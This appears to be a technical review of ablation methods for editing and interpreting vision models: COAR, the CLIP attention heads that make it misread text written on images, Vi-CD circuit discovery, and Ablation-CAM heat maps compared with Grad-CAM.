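Text on an image can trigger a misclassification by CLIP even if nobody tampered with the model's training. CLIP learned to recognise written words as well as objects, so it can classify a mug with the word "taxi" on it as a taxi. On photographs of household objects, CLIP's accuracy was 95 per cent without added text, 51 per cent with text added by computer and 54 per cent with real written labels.

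Shah and colleagues again used pairs of images, with and without computer-added text (15 pairs in the main text, 25 in the appendix). Ablating 300 of the image encoder's 82,944 weight rows raised accuracy on new images with such text to 89 per cent. Accuracy on images with real labels rose to 86 per cent. This is the most convincing of the five results, because the edit also worked on a kind of image that they had not used to choose the components.

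### The missing comparison

The editing experiments do not show that COAR scores are needed to find such edits. The preprint's appendix repeats several of the experiments with other images and classes, but it includes no edits based on single-removal scores, gradients or random choice. COAR predicted the effects of random joint ablations much better than the alternatives did, but editing only requires identifying a few components with extreme effects, so errors in the thousands of middling scores do not matter.

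Single-removal scores are exact when k is 1, and might do nearly as well as COAR when k is 3 or 8, with far fewer runs. When 210 or 300 components are deleted, interactions among them can have a larger total effect, so COAR's advantage should be larger. This is consistent with Ghorbani and Zou's ablations of 40 filters per class, where choosing filters by Shapley value worked better than choosing them by single removals.

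### Silencing the attention heads that read

Two papers from 2026 address the same weakness in CLIP using larger components, and they do compare different ways of choosing them. In *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) looked for attention heads that carry written words to the class token. They studied five CLIP models, all base size or larger, and searched only the last fifth of each model's layers.

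Their method pastes words along the edges of 1,280 unlabelled images, so it is known which patches contain text. It then draws many random directions in each head's output. For one direction, let V_j measure how strongly patch j's value vector points that way, and let A_j be the attention the class token pays to patch j. The head's output in that direction is F = Σ_j A_j × V_j, and its gradient with respect to the raw attention score of patch j is

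A_j × (V_j − F)

The gradient is positive if more attention to the patch would strengthen the output. Suppose a head divides its attention equally between a text patch with V = 3 and an object patch with V = 1. Then F is 2, and the gradients are 0.5 for the text and −0.5 for the object. The method keeps only positive gradients and averages them separately over the text patches and the other patches. The text's share is its average divided by the sum of the two averages, which is 1 in this example. A head's score is its average share over all directions and images, and by default a head counts as text-reading if it scores more than one standard deviation above its layer's mean.

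In those heads, Liu and colleagues make the class token attend only to itself, so each head still writes an output but brings in nothing from the patches. They took this intervention from Dyslexify, an earlier method that uses labelled images to test heads one at a time and greedily builds up a set of them. Defense-Prefix, the other method in the comparison, leaves the image encoder unchanged and learns an extra word to put in the captions.

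The table gives average accuracy over the five models. RTA-100 has 1,000 images with various kinds of added text. Disentangling and PAINT are small sets of photographs with words on sticky notes. For the fourth set, an image generator added neon signs, watermarks and other lettering to 5,000 ImageNet pictures.

| Method | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | Altered ImageNet | No added text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
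| No edit | 55.1 | 51.3 | 54.8 | 57.7 | 81.5 |
| Defense-Prefix | 63.6 | 67.8 | 67.8 | 70.1 | 81.4 |
| Dyslexify | 67.0 | 67.6 | 70.1 | 72.8 | 81.3 |
| Liu and colleagues | 71.7 | 78.7 | 74.7 | 77.0 | 81.0 |

Dyslexify and the new method apply the same intervention, so the average difference of about 6 points comes from which heads they select. The comparison limited Dyslexify to a small sample of labelled images. Dyslexify had reported 68.5, 70.7 and 72.2 per cent on the first three sets when using more data, and these results narrow the gap. PAINT has only 110 images, so one image changes a model's score by 0.9 points.

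The number of heads selected matters, as k does in COAR-EDIT. In ViT-H/14, one of the larger models, the default threshold selected 15 heads and gave 76.3 per cent on RTA-100. A looser threshold selected 24 heads and gave 75.9 per cent, while a stricter one selected 4 and gave 66.5 per cent.

The Disentangling test set comes from the same collection of photographs that Shah and colleagues used. Silencing heads in a base-sized CLIP raised accuracy on this test set from 52.2 to 88.3 per cent, while Shah and colleagues raised accuracy from 54 to 86 per cent by ablating 300 weight rows. The two CLIP models had different training data and the tests used different subsets of images, so the figures do not rank the methods, but they show that ablating very different selections of components can have nearly the same effect. Choosing the heads took 7.5 seconds on one processor.

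The edit helped models that answer questions about images much less. These models read all the patches instead of a class token, so Liu and colleagues zeroed the heads' outputs entirely. Accuracy on questions about images with misleading text rose by 0.01 to 1.7 points in seven models.

### Choosing heads without pasted text

The second paper, *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026), replaces the random directions with learned ones. It trains a sparse dictionary for each head, which breaks the head's output into many features, only a few of them active at once. For each feature, it collects the images that activate it most and measures how similar they are according to CLIP. The images for a Siamese cat feature are alike because they all show cats, while those for a lettering feature include bottles, book covers and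 street signs, which have little in common apart from the writing. Heads whose features have unusually low similarity are therefore suspected of responding to writing.

This "clarity score" needs no pasted text. Silencing the heads it selected raised average accuracy on RTA-100 to 69.9 per cent, but lowered accuracy on images without added text by an average of 1.0 points, and by about 3 points in the largest model. Liu and colleagues reduced the average loss to 0.2 points by silencing a head only on images where its output to the class token was unusually large, though accuracy on RTA-100 then fell to 67.7 per cent.

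They also looked for cases where the score fails. When they pasted words from a list of only five onto the scoring images, the score's ranking of the heads in ViT-H/14 had a correlation of 0.00 with the measured effect of silencing each one. Two pictures with the same word are similar according to CLIP, so features for lettering no longer looked scattered. Measuring similarity with DINOv2, which was trained without captions, restored the correlation to 0.28.

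Ranking these heads by text share gave almost the same order with scrambled letters as with real words, with a correlation of 0.98 in ViT-B/16 and 0.79 in ViT-H/14, so the heads seem to respond to the look of writing rather than to legible words. In ViT-B/16, even a blank border gave a ranking that partly matched the measured effects, so some of its "text-reading" heads may just attend to the edges of the picture, where the method pastes words.

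The small losses on ordinary images also call for caution, because recognising ImageNet objects seldom requires reading. These tests would not detect most of the harm to a task that does require it, such as telling two medicines apart by their labels.

### Whether locating an effect shows where to edit

All these edits assume that the components responsible for an effect are the right place to change it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues questioned this for language models in *Does localization inform editing?* (2023). According to Shah and colleagues' summary, they found that locating a factual association in a language model does not necessarily help to edit it.

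An attribution score measures what a component does now, but someone editing a classifier needs to know what the component could do if its weights were changed. Suppose that on a picture of a beagle, the fox logit is 1 higher than the beagle logit, and component a adds 3 to the fox logit. Attribution identifies component a, and ablating it corrects the answer. Component d adds nothing to any logit, so its score is zero. But someone who can rewrite weights could make d add 2 to the beagle logit, which would also correct the answer and might change the predictions on fewer other pictures.

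Shah and colleagues reply that the question is still open. They cite Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), who found that some methods correctly locate memorised data in tests where the experimenters already know its location, and other work in which localisation improved the calibration of fine-tuned language models. They count their own five experiments as further support.

Those experiments test a narrower question than the one the objection raises. COAR-EDIT can only ablate, and ablating d would change nothing, so it cannot make the alternative edit that makes localisation a poor guide. A COAR score predicts the effect of ablation. A successful edit by ablation confirms that prediction for a small, deliberately chosen set of components, which usefully adds to tests on random sets, but it is little evidence about where to rewrite weights. Shah and colleagues expect that ablation is not the most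 effective way to edit a model.

A successful edit is also uncertain evidence about the cause of an error. Zeroing a filter can leave a constant after batch normalisation, and that constant may itself change the prediction. The edit would still work in that case, but the filter may not have caused the error.

Liu and colleagues make a more direct comparison, though still only for edits that silence heads. They ranked heads in five ways and measured how well each ranking agreed with the effect of silencing each head alone. For three of the rankings, they also silenced the chosen heads together and recorded the gain in accuracy on images with added text. The table shows these three, with gains in percentage points. "Shared" means one dictionary for all the heads in a layer.

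| Ranking | Agreement, ViT-B/16 | Gain, ViT-B/16 | Agreement, ViT-H/14 | Gain, ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity, one dictionary per head | 0.71 | 19.1 | 0.40 | 14.9 |
| Text share, shared dictionary | 0.58 | 14.4 | 0.34 | 17.6 |
| Text share, one dictionary per head | 0.57 | 12.5 | 0.35 | 15.3 |

Of these three rankings, the one that agreed best with the single-head effects gave the best edit in the smaller model, but the one that agreed least gave the best edit in the larger model. If heads interact, those with the largest individual effects need not form the best group to ablate together. The result fits this expectation, but it comes from only three rankings, and the groups may differ in size.

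Testing the objection would require edits that rewrite weights. A researcher could separately fine-tune three groups of filters in the backdoored network: the 25 that COAR identifies, 25 with scores near zero, and 25 chosen at random. Each run would use the same training images and allow the same loss on unmarked images. If the network learned to ignore the blue square equally well in all three runs, Hase and colleagues' point would hold for image classifiers too.

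## Finding the subnetwork or image region behind a prediction

COAR-EDIT treats a classifier as a list of components and deletes a few of them. Researchers also use ablation to find circuits, which are small sets of connections between components that are enough to reproduce one behaviour, such as recognising zebras. They ablate the connections one after another and drop those that matter little. They can also turn the ablation scores of single channels into a heat map of the image region that supported a class.

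### Why circuits are harder to find in vision models

Most methods for finding circuits come from work on language models. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) gives several reasons why finding them is harder in a vision transformer. One is that a vision transformer processes hundreds of patches, while studies of language models usually use short texts. If a circuit records which position sends information to which, each pair of components has 225 ordered pairs of positions for a 15-word sentence and 38,809 for an image with 196 patches and a class token.

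Another reason is that nobody has defined the task in advance. A language study can choose a narrow task, such as naming the person who receives a gift, so that every test sentence calls for the same steps. An image classifier may reach the same answer through different steps for different images of one class, so a circuit averaged over the class may not describe any of them. Features in vision models are also harder to describe in words.

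The paper's own method, the residual replacement model, builds a circuit for a single image and averages over the patches. It trains a sparse dictionary for each layer to split the residual stream into features. It selects the k features in the last layer that most affect the class logit, then the k features in the preceding layer that most affect those, and so on back to the first layer. It estimates these effects with gradients, using each feature's median as the replacement value. For a picture of a Granny Smith apple, the selected features responded to green in the early layers and to round shapes from layer 6, and one in layer 9 responded only to Granny Smiths.

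The paper measures how much of the output a circuit preserves:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full network) − m(nothing))

Here m is the class logit minus the average logit. Averaged over circuits of many sizes, faithfulness was 94 per cent for a standard vision transformer, 85 per cent for DINOv2 and 82 per cent for CLIP, compared with 27 to 30 per cent for random circuits. Much of this came from a correction for noisy gradients. Without it, faithfulness for the standard vision transformer was 74 per cent.

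The reverse test, ablating the selected features and keeping the rest, was less informative. It removed 99.6 per cent of the standard transformer's output on average, but ablating random features removed 78.1 per cent. The figure for random features is high partly because the averages include very large circuits. Even so, a large loss after ablating a circuit is weak evidence that the circuit was correctly identified.

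The features belong to the residual stream, so these circuits do not identify the attention heads or MLPs that produced them.

### The graph behind Vi-CD

In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) present Vi-CD, a method that represents a vision transformer as a graph. The nodes are the input, the attention heads, the MLPs and the logits. An edge connects a node to any later node that reads its output from the residual stream. Ablating an edge changes the sender's output only for the receiver on that edge.

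Vi-CD keeps the graph small by giving all the heads in a layer one shared input node, although each head still sends its output separately. A base vision transformer with 12 layers of 12 heads then has 2,041 edges: 870 into attention, 1,014 into MLPs and 157 into the logits. Li and Janson's graph of GPT-2-small, which has the same number of layers and heads, has 32,491 edges because every head has its own inputs. Because heads in a layer share an input node, Vi-CD cannot detect when only one of them uses a connection.

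The replacement values come from edited photographs. For each image, a segmentation program cuts out the object and an inpainting program fills the gap with plausible background. If r_u is the output of sender u, the input to a node is

input = Σ_u [i_u × r_u(original) + (1 − i_u) × r_u(inpainted)]

where i_u is 1 if the edge from u is in the circuit and 0 if it is not. This is resample ablation with a closely matched image.

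A dropped edge therefore still carries information about the background. When a circuit keeps a tenth of the edges, the other nine tenths still supply everything except the object, so the result doesn't show that the network would work with those connections cut. Edges that carry only background barely change between the two versions, so the procedure tends to drop them. Żukowska and colleagues count this as an advantage because the circuit then describes how the network recognises the object. But it also makes the method unsuitable for testing whether a classifier identifies waterbirds by the water behind them.

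### Pruning one edge at a time

1. Collect 128 images of a class that the network classifies correctly, with their inpainted versions.
2. Ablate one edge and measure how far the class logit moves.
3. If the change is below a threshold, drop the edge for good. Otherwise restore it.
4. Test the next edge with all the earlier removals still in place.
5. When every edge has had its turn, measure the accuracy of what remains.

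The paper's appendix reverses the rule in step 3, apparently by mistake. Testing each edge once on 128 images takes about 261,000 forward passes per circuit.

The result depends on the threshold and on the order of the tests. Suppose edges A and B back each other up like the two redundant blocks, so the class logit is 4 with both intact, 3.5 with either one ablated, and 0 with both ablated. With a threshold of 1, testing A first drops it, because the logit falls by only 0.5. Ablating B then lowers the logit by another 3.5, so B stays. Testing B first would keep A instead. With a threshold of 0.4, both edges stay. Scoring each edge only in the intact network would be worse at a threshold of 1, because both edges would be dropped and the logit would fall to 0.

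Small losses can also accumulate over hundreds of removals that each pass the test. Żukowska and colleagues therefore chose the thresholds to keep more than 80 per cent of the original performance. In ViT-B, a standard classifier trained on ImageNet, the thresholds range from 0.016 for miniature poodles to 0.072 for garbage trucks. In OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, they range from 0.0004 to 0.001, presumably because its logits are on a smaller scale. When the threshold is low, the test shows only that an edge moved the logit very little. Comparison with a size-matched null could show whether the remaining edges matter because of the information they carry.

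### Size and faithfulness of the class circuits

Żukowska and colleagues measure a circuit's faithfulness as its accuracy on images of its class. In ViT-B, circuits with fewer than 10 per cent of the edges (about 200) had nearly perfect accuracy. OpenCLIP's circuits were also small and accurate.

The comparison methods used the same graph but estimated each edge's effect from gradients. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses a single gradient and did little better in ViT-B than dropping edges at random. EAP-IG, which uses integrated gradients, did better but needed about ten times as many edges as Vi-CD to reach similar accuracy. Averaging gradients over 10 steps instead of 3 made little difference.

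Unlike these methods, Vi-CD measures real ablations and tests each edge after earlier ones have been removed. The comparison does not separate the effects of these two advantages. Ranking the edges by the measured effect of ablating each one alone in the intact network would separate them, and would take about as many forward passes as Vi-CD.

High accuracy on one class is also an incomplete test of faithfulness, because a circuit that predicted "zebra" for every image would score perfectly on zebras. It is unclear which classes the paper covers. The main text describes circuits for every ImageNet class, but the appendix describes circuits for the ten classes of Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, and lists thresholds for 20 classes.

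Circuits for related classes overlapped more. In OpenCLIP, the circuit for Pembroke corgis shared more edges with the circuit for Cardigan corgis than with the one for revolvers. The revolver circuit was most similar to those for rifles and assault rifles. The measure was Jaccard similarity, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. This also depends on circuit size: if one circuit has 100 edges and another has the same 100 plus 100 more, their similarity is 0.5. A different threshold can therefore make two classes look less alike.

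Circuits found for the same class from different samples of 128 images had similarities of 0.6 to 0.8, which means that two circuits of 100 edges each would share 75 to 89 edges. Żukowska and colleagues attribute the differences to redundancy, since several overlapping subnetworks can do the same job, and to early choices between similar components that affect later ones, as with edges A and B. Edges that start at attention heads were the least stable. Larger samples gave more consistent circuits, so a circuit found from only a few images is less reliable.

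### Typographic and two-class circuits

To find the circuit behind typographic attacks on CLIP, Żukowska and colleagues swapped the roles of the images. The image with added text became the original, and the same image without text supplied the replacements, so the circuit had to preserve the wrong answer. They found circuits for 13 words that often fooled OpenCLIP.

They then tested these circuits by steering, a milder edit than deleting heads. For each component in the circuit, they computed the average difference between its output with and without the text, then subtracted the part of its output along that direction. The table gives percentages averaged over the words. "Fooled" is the share of images that the network assigned to the added word.

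| Added text | Fooled, before | Fooled, after | Accuracy without text, before | Accuracy without text, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large word | 39.1 | 2.8 | 57.0 | 55.8 |
| Many small words | 39.4 | 1.6 | 57.1 | 55.7 |
| Words around the border | 39.5 | 3.1 | 57.1 | 49.9 |

The large drop in successful attacks partly reflects the researchers' choice to report the steering strength at which attacks fell by 90 per cent. The loss of accuracy at that strength is more informative, and it was small except for text around the border. Steering the same number of edges outside the circuit did not reduce the attacks until accuracy had fallen badly, so the choice of edges mattered.

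Random edges did better in another experiment, in which OpenCLIP matched harmless photographs with captions, some of which had words for weapons inserted. The model picked an altered caption 11.7 per cent of the time. Steering with circuits for three kinds of gun lowered this to between 4.9 and 5.7 per cent, and steering random sets of the same number of edges lowered it to about 9 per cent. So about 40 per cent of the improvement did not depend on finding the right edges.

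The two-class experiments come closer to testing whether a class circuit can tell its class from another. Żukowska and colleagues combined the circuits for two Imagenette classes in OpenCLIP and ran images of both classes through the combined circuits, with all thousand ImageNet classes as possible answers. They report that the combined circuits could classify the images without further training.

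They also searched for circuits on mixed sets of images, half from each of two classes. Most of the edges in these two-class circuits had also appeared in the separate circuits for both classes. They conclude that the network distinguishes two classes with the same pathways it uses to recognise each one. But edges that both classes need cannot by themselves show how the network tells a church from a golf ball, and many of them may be general-purpose edges that the network needs for any image. Li and Subramani found that heads and MLPs can play a similar general role in language models.

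### Ablation-CAM

A circuit shows which connections a prediction depends on, but not where in the image the evidence is. *Ablation-CAM* (Desai and Ramaswamy, 2020) uses channel ablations to make a heat map of that evidence. Each channel of the last convolutional layer is a coarse map of where some pattern occurs. The method sums these maps, giving more weight to channels whose removal lowers the class score more.

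Let y be the class score of the intact network, y_k the score with channel k set to zero, and A_k the map of channel k. Then

w_k = (y − y_k) / y

heat map = ReLU(Σ_k w_k × A_k)

The ReLU removes positions where the evidence counts against the class, and the resulting map is then enlarged to the size of the image. Dividing by the score y rescales the map, and would also reverse every sign if y were negative.

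Suppose a layer has two channels on a two-by-two grid, and the beagle score is 10. Zeroing channel 1 lowers it to 6 and zeroing channel 2 lowers it to 9, so the weights are 0.4 and 0.1.

| Position | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Heat map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 5 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Top right | 1 | 2 | 0.6 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 6 | 0.6 |

The heat map is brightest at the top left. The largest single value, 6, is at the bottom right of channel 2, but the beagle score depends much less on that channel.

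### Comparison with Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM builds the same kind of weighted sum but uses average gradients as the weights. Saturation can therefore make it miss channels that the prediction depends on, a problem that ablation avoids.

To compare the methods, Desai and Ramaswamy kept only the pixels that each heat map ranked highest and measured how far the network's confidence in the class fell. A smaller fall suggests that the map highlighted more useful pixels. The last two columns give the percentage of images on which each method did better.

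| Network | Pixels kept | Fall, Ablation-CAM | Fall, Grad-CAM | Ablation-CAM better | Grad-CAM better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 20% | 76.4% | 80.7% | 56.0 | 34.6 |
| VGG-16 | 30% | 38.9% | 43.4% | 48.9 | 32.8 |
| VGG-16 | 50% | 34.5% | 40.3% | 50.6 | 29.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 20% | 31.0% | 31.7% | 40.1 | 34.8 |

Ablation-CAM has a modest advantage in AlexNet and VGG-16 and almost none in ResNet-50. Desai and Ramaswamy explain that ResNet-50 lacks the stack of fully connected layers that the other two have after their convolutions. It averages each channel over the grid and computes the logits with a single linear layer, so

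class logit = b + Σ_k v_k × average(A_k)

where v_k is a learned weight. The gradient for channel k is proportional to v_k whatever the image, and it cannot level off. Zeroing the channel lowers the logit by exactly v_k × average(A_k). The maps are therefore similar but not identical, because Ablation-CAM gives extra weight to channels that are strongly active.

### Cost and interactions between channels

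Grad-CAM takes one forward and one backward pass per image. Ablation-CAM needs a separate run for every channel in the layer, or 512 runs for VGG-16 and 2,048 for ResNet-50. The *ablation cam* code in the pytorch-grad-cam library stores the target layer's output to avoid full passes, but it still reruns any layers before the target. How much computation this avoids depends on how much of the network the target includes. For ResNet-50's last layer, the formula above gives all 2,048 effects on the logit from one ordinary pass.

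Ablation-CAM treats the channels as independent, since it adds up the results of single removals. In ResNet-50 this is exact for the logit, which is a sum over channels. In VGG-16 the fully connected layers can make channels redundant. Suppose two channels respond to a beagle's ears, and the class score is 4 with both, 3.5 with only one and 0 with neither. Each gets a weight of 0.125. A third channel responds to grass, and zeroing it lowers the score to 3, so its weight is 0.25. If all three are equally active in their own regions, the ears and the grass are equally bright in the heatmap. But zeroing both ear channels would lower the score by four times as much as zeroing the grass channel.

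The pixel test in the comparison with Grad-CAM cannot reliably detect this kind of error, because it measures only the final output. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, studied a related test, insertion, which reveals an image's pixels in order of importance and records the class probability at each step. They optimised heat maps directly for this test and got the highest scores of any method they compared, although the maps were fragmented and noisy.

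To find out how the revealed pixels produced the prediction, they ablated channels near the end of VGG-16 and ResNet-50. Using the complete image, they repeatedly zeroed whichever remaining channel lowered the class probability most, until the probability had halved. They then repeated the insertion test without those channels. The optimised maps kept about 80 per cent of their scores, so the networks were classifying the partly revealed images correctly largely through channels other than those that had supported the class on the complete image.

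Zhang and McMillan's search removes channels in sequence, as Vi-CD does with edges, so it can detect some of the redundancy that Ablation-CAM misses.
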